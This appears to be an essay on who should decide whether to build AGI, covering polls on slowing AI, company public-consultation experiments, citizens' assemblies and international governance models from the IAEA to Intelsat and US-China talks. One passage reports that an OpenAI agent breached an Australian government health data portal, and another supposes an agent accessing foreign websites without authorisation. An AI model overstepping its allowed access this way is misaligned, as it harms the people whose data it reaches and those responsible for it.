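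Amodei's worry that legislatures are slow is reasonable for Claude's constitution, which Anthropic revises as its models change. If the constitution were law, a legislature might need a year to correct a bad rule. The worry is a much weaker reason not to ask legislatures whether to build AGI, because they can allow or forbid something without drafting the details. The Cambridge city council, for example, paused the riskier genetic experiments two weeks after its first hearing.

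The labs also set much of the timetable. Lovely points out that Amodei thinks "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as 2027. If Amodei is right about both dates, the labs will build it before any joint oversight exists, unless they wait. A slow legislature is therefore at least as much a reason for the labs to slow down as to go ahead without one.

Lovely goes beyond his evidence when he writes that people would never vote for AGI. He asks Amodei whether any country would choose a technology meant to replace its people's labour, and whether a citizens' assembly or a national referendum would permit recursive self-improvement. Nobody has held such a vote, so the closest evidence comes from polls.

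### What people tell pollsters

Several commentators cite a September 2026 poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this and 26 percent saw a moderate risk. The headlines combine these groups into a single figure of 63 percent.

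Pollsters asked about the pace of AI in several ways that month, just after Amodei had called for a slowdown. The table summarises their questions and gives results from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). It also includes two polls from late 2025, one from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and one reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

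| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety "can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
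| AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Should development wait for proof of safety? | Just under two-thirds would wait |
| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

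The Quinnipiac sample size and dates come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

People gave different answers when the choices changed. Nearly half wanted a pause when the main alternative was to carry on, but only 30 percent wanted to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. Similarly, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few respondents to YouGov's survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September wanted to stop AI altogether, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. It would be hard to slow down and also outpace China unless China slowed down too, but respondents did not have to choose between the two.

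Politico's question also included an argument for a pause. People who chose that option were agreeing that AI was already good enough, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same questions in six countries. The report describes a majority for a pause, but its own figures range from 45 percent support in Germany to 51 percent in Britain.

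The evidence that people want binding rules is firmer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This result is more informative than most because the question mentioned a drawback. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for regulation, and its wording may have raised support. In one question, it told people about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before asking what they thought of government tests (full results in AI Policy Institute, 2026).

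Fewer polls ask about superintelligence itself. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the same institute, and 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Three years later Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's plan to ban it, and more than two-thirds agreed with the plan, according to Common Dreams. The result somewhat supports Lovely's prediction, but the plan combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and a new agency, so it is hard to tell which part people liked.

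Americans are clearer about whom they distrust than about whom they want in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should make decisions about advanced AI, companies came fourth. But in June 2026 most people also doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). Few told AP-NORC that either party was better at handling AI, and Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate it.

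### Should a majority in the polls decide?

A regulator can't learn from polls how dangerous a model is, although polls do suggest how little risk people are willing to accept. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against treating majority opinion as a good guide to the real risk of extinction. The figures also depend heavily on the wording of the question. One-third of Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction in the ABC poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's, and 73 percent told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned. All three figures may be accurate, since each poll asked something different.

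Pollsters also learn little about what people would give up. Almost three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to back a candidate who wanted stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Some of them presumably cared more about prices or immigration when they voted in November. For the same reason, the Democrats' victory in Congress doesn't show what voters think about AI, which is one reason to ask about it separately.

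Some campaigners would make public approval a condition of developing superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, a petition from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and until the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in HITRECORD's *Why would you want to build an AI that’s smarter than humans?* phrased the second condition as "the public actually wants it".

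In every poll but one, most Americans thought Apollo was not worth its cost, so a public veto decided by polls would have stopped it. People who admire Apollo as a democratic project and also want a public veto over AGI therefore need to explain how those two views are consistent.

They could answer that superintelligence, unlike Apollo, might endanger everyone, and that extinction is irreversible. This is a good reason to demand more consent for AGI than for Apollo, but it does not explain why a poll is the right way to obtain it.

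A better answer, which drops polling as the test, is that Congress voted publicly for Apollo every year, regardless of the polls. There has never been such a vote on AGI, so the complaint that nobody chose the labs would be just as strong if the next poll favoured AGI.

### What the companies have asked

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. It chose them from nearly a thousand that applied, and suggested questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures. The teams recruited their own participants. Their methods ranged from deliberative polling, in which people answer questions before and after discussing them, to asking members of a community to search a model for faults. The teams produced prototypes and reports, and OpenAI set up a small team to continue the work, though the company had said from the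 start that it would not be bound by the results.

The Odyssean Institute calls this closer to market research than to democracy. It observes that OpenAI asked how its systems could improve democracy rather than how it could develop them democratically. The institute promotes its own rival method of citizen deliberation, but its description of who held the power is correct.

Anthropic ran its experiment the same year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. They recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions online. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, and about half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own.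 They then trained a small experimental model on the public constitution. It did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. The public had this small influence on the product because the company chose to allow it.

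The Odyssean Institute criticises the quality of some contributions, such as "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for explaining too little about the task and the limits of language models. This criticism seems fair, since it is hard to expect considered judgements from a short online task. Participants cast a few dozen votes each, whereas the Cambridge board spent about 100 hours hearing testimony and deliberating.

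If Torres means that the companies never consulted anyone, that is wrong. But Lovely is right about what the companies left out, because neither consultation let people say that the company should not build its next model.

The Collective Intelligence Project itself wants the public to have more say than this. Its *Shared Code* proposes councils of experts and ordinary people that would consider, among other things, "whether and how to pursue AI development in general". Their decisions might or might not be binding, and a council could hold a seat on a company's board. A council's representative on Anthropic's seven-member board could read board papers and object, but the other six members could outvote her.

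Governments have not gone much further. In early 2024 Belgium, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, brought together a panel of 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss how Europe should handle AI. The panel met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote recommendations. No EU institution had to act on them, and negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act before the panel first met.

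### How to give an assembly force

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, doubts that more participation is the right remedy. He thinks it uses a lot of resources, and would prefer to make the existing work of government more democratic. This objection applies more to an assembly that only advises a company than to one that contributes to a legislature's decision, as Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion suggests.

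The Irish constitution had prohibited nearly all abortions since 1983, and only a referendum could change it. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen at random to reflect the population, with a judge as chair. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women affected by the ban. In April 2017, 87 percent of members voted against keeping the ban as it stood, and 64 percent favoured allowing abortion whatever the reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations and also proposed removing the ban. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove it, and that December parliament passed a law permitting abortion.

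The assembly could not change the law itself. Its work had an effect because parliament had required the government to respond to every recommendation, and because politicians then chose to hold a referendum. They did not act on the assembly's proposal for fixed parliamentary terms. Voters may also disagree. In March 2024 they rejected two constitutional changes on the family and care that came from a later assembly's work, although the government had altered that assembly's wording.

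For AGI, the easiest step would be to legally require legislators to respond to citizens' assemblies. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, parliament must debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar American law could require Congress to explain publicly why it rejected an assembly's recommendations on AGI. That would improve accountability but would not give citizens the power to decide.

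Congress could go further and promise to vote on the assembly's proposal, without amendments, within perhaps 60 days. Committee leaders could not then quietly let the proposal lapse without a vote. Either chamber could still break the promise by changing its own rules, but its members would have to do so openly.

The United States has no national referendum, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, lets citizens force a statewide vote on a proposed law if they collect enough signatures. The Austrians who opposed the Zwentendorf nuclear plant could not force a vote this way. Californians could, in principle, vote on whether labs in the state may let AI systems build their successors without human approval. The AI companies could spend heavily on the campaign, as Uber, Lyft and their allies did in 2020, when they spent about $200 million to win a Californian vote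 on the status of their drivers. The AI companies could also move the work elsewhere, and Congress could override the result.

Whoever writes an assembly's question has a great deal of power over the answer. Ireland's parliament let its assembly consider whether to keep the ban, while Anthropic's participants could only suggest rules for a chatbot that the company had already decided to build. An assembly on AGI would need to be free to reject building it, and to finish before the labs had made the decision themselves. The Irish process took about two years from the assembly's first meeting to the new law, and a frontier lab can release several models in that time. A legislature that wanted an assembly to have a real say over recursive self-improvement would therefore have to pause that work while the assembly met.

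## Could an international body govern AGI development?

An international body could in principle govern AGI development if the United States and China let inspectors into their data centres, or if the countries that control the supply of advanced chips agreed to build AGI together. By December 2026 neither had happened. The two governments had begun to talk about AI risks and the United Nations had begun to study them, but no international body could approve, inspect or stop a lab's work.

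### People who have no vote

Americans could give their consent through an act of Congress, and Californians through a referendum, but AI can also harm people in other countries. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians do not elect the government that regulates OpenAI, so they could not have voted for stricter rules beforehand or voted anyone out for lax rules afterwards. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a country running a government project would also have trouble justifying decisions that could affect all of humanity, even if its own voters approved.

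One objection to international governance is that international bodies are further from voters than any parliament. Citizens elect a legislature, the government appoints an ambassador, and the ambassador casts one vote among dozens. Citizens who dislike the result can hardly punish anybody for it. Many of the governments in such a body would not be elected. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, would have as much say as India, with 1.4 billion.

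Both arguments are sound, but the first mainly concerns legitimacy and the second accountability. National legislatures could reduce the accountability problem by ratifying the treaty, questioning their country's representative in public and attaching conditions to their contributions. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is more than an ordinary AI bill needs. But once the country had joined, Congress could not change the body's rules by itself and could only refuse to fund the body or withdraw from it.

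### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments tried to put a dangerous technology under international control in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

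The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country, and was secretly building its own bomb. The commission approved the plan in December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not adopt it without Soviet consent.

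An AI treaty could fail over which side makes the first concession. Washington would probably want to inspect Chinese data centres before it slowed American labs, while Beijing might want an end to chip restrictions before it allowed inspections.

### An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with a more modest task than Baruch's authority. It sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy, but it owns no power stations. Belfield counted 178 member states in 2024. Each has one vote in the agency's general conference, but a board of 35 countries makes most of the important decisions.

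Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states have not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The agency has few ways to punish a state that has. It can suspend technical help and report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

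Belfield's AI version would set common safety standards, check that labs and data centres followed them, and help poorer countries use AI. He expects it to grow out of cooperation between the government institutes that already test models. Inspectors might begin with remote checks. For example, they could send a cryptographic challenge to a random chip. If the reply came late, they could infer that somebody was using the chip for an undeclared training run, without learning what it was computing.

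Critics object that uranium is physical and AI is software. Belfield replies that although a finished model is easy to copy, training one is hard to hide. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear exporters control. His argument assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power. He accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or learnt to spread training over many sites.

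He underestimated another objection, that governments do not agree on the danger. In 2024 he saw a "remarkable degree of agreement" that frontier AI could threaten national security. Two years later the American president called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

The agency would also need something to withhold from countries that did not comply. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would register every advanced chip and audit who held it, and countries whose AI rules the agency had not certified could not import any. Manufacturers might eventually build in a lock that prevented a large training run from starting until every party had approved it. The parties would then have the power to permit or block large training runs, which no legislature has today. But the agreement would work best against countries that import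 their chips, and the United States would be leading it.

Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that inspection rules differ between countries. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep them choose which civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate that followed this pattern would examine every country except the United States and China, where it would be most useful. The American and Soviet arms treaties are a closer precedent, because each side inspected the other's missiles. Belfield mentions an AI counterpart to them as a possible fifth institution but does not develop it.

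He also wants his agency to promote AI and police it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. This would give poorer countries a reason to join, but the American Atomic Energy Commission lost public trust by doing both jobs. The two jobs conflict less at the IAEA, which leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. An AI agency that ruled on whether models were safe would be closer to the American commission.

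### A joint laboratory like CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has about two dozen member states, nearly all of them European. Each has one vote on CERN's council and pays according to its national income. CERN does not carry out inspections, but it can deny access to its machines, and in November 2024 it ended its cooperation with Russia over the war in Ukraine.

European governments pooled their money in CERN because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield sees costs rising in the same way in AI. He also likes that CERN's members could decide on each new machine separately, and an AI laboratory's members could do the same for each generation of models. That would give governments a regular chance to stop, much as Apollo's annual budget did.

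CERN, however, spends less than $2 billion a year, roughly what the four largest American builders of data centres plan to spend every day in 2026. CERN also publishes its results and does no military work. A laboratory that published a frontier model's files would make them available to every government and criminal group.

To avoid being just another competitor, a joint laboratory would also have to absorb the private labs, as in the merger Altman called the "Demis plan", or restrain them. Belfield would do this gradually, by selling the best chips first to the joint project and perhaps eventually only to it.

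### How Intelsat shared out control

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. It sold a service and paid its owners a return, so it resembles the AI industry more than CERN does. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat's early history for lessons.

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. COMSAT, the satellite company Congress created in 1962, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any international agreement existed. But the government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union and a system that reached poor countries. It expected the telephone company AT&T to build a network that served mainly rich countries if left to itself.

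American officials kept the first negotiations away from the United Nations because they feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country there. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT, a private company, represented the United States on the governing committee of countries. It also managed the satellite system day to day and hired other companies to build the satellites, but the committee had to approve its most important decisions.

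Votes followed each country's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which increased the American share. The agreement set these starting shares:

| Member | Share of votes |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Other European members | 9.9% |
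| Canada | 3.75% |
| Australia | 2.75% |
| Japan | 2.0% |

Forethought gives the American share of the votes as 60.1 percent, which is probably a slip for 61. New members could take at most 17 percent of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. A share of 60.1 percent could therefore fall to 49.9, but Forethought says the United States could never lose its majority. A share of 61 percent could fall no lower than 50.6, which fits that statement.

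Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Suppose that in 1965 the United States wanted to give a satellite contract to one company and all the Europeans preferred another.

1. The United States needs 73.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan support it, which makes 69.5 percent, so the proposal fails.
2. If Britain changes sides, the total rises to 77.9 percent and the proposal passes.
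3. If no European changes sides within 60 days, the extra requirement for contracts falls from 12.5 points to 8.5. The total needed is now 69.5 percent, which is exactly what the United States and its three supporters have.
4. If Japan joins the Europeans, the total is 67.5 percent and the proposal still fails.

The Europeans could therefore delay the contract but not block it permanently, and Japan could decide the matter with 2 percent of the votes. The Americans could block anything, since all the others together had only 39 percent. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, so the rules may mainly have given them a reason to bargain.

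Besides votes, the allies received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their countries' investment if their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so this was a good bargain for them.

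Intelsat's governance also improved. The interim agreements required members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager over the next six years. A new assembly gave each country one vote, though shareholding still determined who sat on the board that ran the business.

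The United States accepted this because it cared most about the early choices. It persuaded Intelsat to use satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poor countries and the American army, instead of the lower-orbiting ones AT&T preferred. So governments decided what to build, which is the decision they find hardest to influence in AI. They also moved quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after the signing and covered the world in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

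American allies would have more bargaining power over AGI than they had over satellites, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips, that American labs cannot yet replace. But AGI would have much greater military uses, which would make the United States less willing to share it, and governments own little of the technology. The satellite network also needed ground stations in other countries, so the Americans had to ask those countries for consent, whereas OpenAI can sell ChatGPT in most countries without building anything there.

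### Belfield's ranking of three kinds of project

Belfield's four institutions are national regulation triggered by computing power, the inspectorate, the chip agreement, and a joint project to build frontier AI. The US would lead the joint project, and companies and American allies would take part. Belfield compares it with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks each from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

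| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: nobody can steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it releases nothing before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
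| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they do not show how far apart the options are. Adding the ranks together would be a mistake, because a project that never starts achieves nothing on the other six criteria.

The ranking for legitimacy looks generous. Belfield thinks every voting system he considers risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the United States to decide after consulting its partners. They could complain or withdraw their money and chips, which gives them some influence, but it is hard to see why Australians or Germans would regard a decision as theirs when their governments had no vote on it. His preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies helped pay for development and the United States kept first access. He admits that the programme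 is notorious for delays and overspending.

His argument about misuse is better. A president could start a secret training run more easily at a national laboratory than at an international one, where several governments had to know the schedule and the amount of computing power. Partners who could see the work might also reassure other countries that nobody was preparing a surprise attack.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

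Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the partners real votes. It is a work-in-progress note with a draft treaty, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chipmaking. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing labs to do the work. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access, a share of the equity, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that stayed out and kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

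The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

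If all nine founders wanted to release a model, they would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds they needed. A release would also need the support of six founders, so if the United States and four others were in favour and four were against, it would fail whatever the newer members thought. This second test may be the more important one. Companies could buy shares but not vote them. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the rules counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5 percent, enough to pass the first test alone.

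Votes would mean little if one country could seize the data centres, so the project would put half of them outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a stolen part. The switches would give small countries an unusually direct power to stop the system, provided that engineers could make them work and that no government wanting to keep the system had already disabled them.

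The author tentatively thinks such a project is the best feasible way to manage the arrival of superintelligence. It might have enough of a lead to pause for months at a dangerous moment, and no single country would control the result. Part of the author's reasoning is Forethought's argument that company boards were never designed to hold political power. But the author worries about how unusual the arrangement would be, about slow or incompetent decisions, and about concentrating power in one project when well-regulated private companies might do better. The project would also train models three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, to stay ahead. That would bring AGI sooner, which the author would accept in exchange for more control over when to slow down.

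He calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world and defends it only as the best that seems possible. The nine countries have about 9 percent of the world's people, roughly twice the American share, so the plan does little to answer the objection that a national vote excludes everyone else.

It is also unclear whether the United States would join. To persuade it, its allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. The author concedes that governments are nowhere near considering many of these threats today, and expects the threats to become credible only if leaders believe that superintelligence is close.

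### With or without China

Including China would make any project more representative and remove the main reason for a race. Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable, because one side might steal the models. Forethought's proposal raises the concern that authoritarian governments would get a say in what superintelligence values. It would encourage China to join later as an ordinary member, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding members partly to make that easier.

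Excluding China is also risky. Belfield thinks a country that saw itself losing a race to AGI could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating measures from sanctions to military strikes. He hopes that showing China some of the project's test results would make negotiation more attractive.

Exclusion also relies on keeping advanced chips from China, which may not work for long. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy because it wanted to develop its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, a chip agreement would lose most of its power to constrain China, the country it matters most for.

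The case for including China depends on what the body does. A joint laboratory could reasonably start without China, because it has to share its secrets with its members. An inspectorate has to reassure the United States and China about each other, and if it could not enter Chinese data centres, it would give American labs no reason to slow down.

### What the United States and China have agreed

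The US and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both plans. It responded less warmly to Trump's preferred name for the technology, saying only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

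The announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. Triolo thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to another country's websites would be likely to trigger use of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shut a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify on Triolo's account but not on Chan's.

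Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, despite Chinese objections.

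Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

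Trump then announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. At the summit he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

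So far, the two governments can use the dialogue to decide what they discuss and which testing methods they share, and either can choose to send a warning through the channel. Neither the dialogue nor the channel can be used to give orders to a lab. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even so, a warning within hours would have been useful to Australia, which is not part of the channel and learnt of its breach only months later.

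### The United Nations and Amodei's alternative

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report on the evidence. They can choose what to study but cannot recommend particular policies. The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use it to compare rules and issue statements, but it cannot bind them. Neither body covers military AI.

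Small countries have a place in the UN process that they would not get in Forethought's project or in talks between Washington and Beijing. The UN's panel may also help reduce the disagreement about risk that has held up proposals for an inspectorate, since governments are more likely to trust findings that no single country controls. But the panel has no right to enter a lab or see an unreleased model, so its experts depend on what companies publish or agree to show them.

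Dario Amodei prefers something between a UN body and a purely American one. In his September interview with CBS, he was willing to give up Anthropic's technology to "the right combination of governments". Obsolete reports that when asked whether he would hand over the company, he became vaguer and suggested some form of oversight or joint governance. Joint oversight might let Anthropic keep building what it likes while admitting inspectors from several democracies, whereas under joint governance a board of governments, like the one in Forethought's plan, could tell the company to build something else.

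His remark does not commit Anthropic to either, and only governments could create such a body, but they could begin without a treaty. Anthropic has already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it could invite some from the governments of other democracies.
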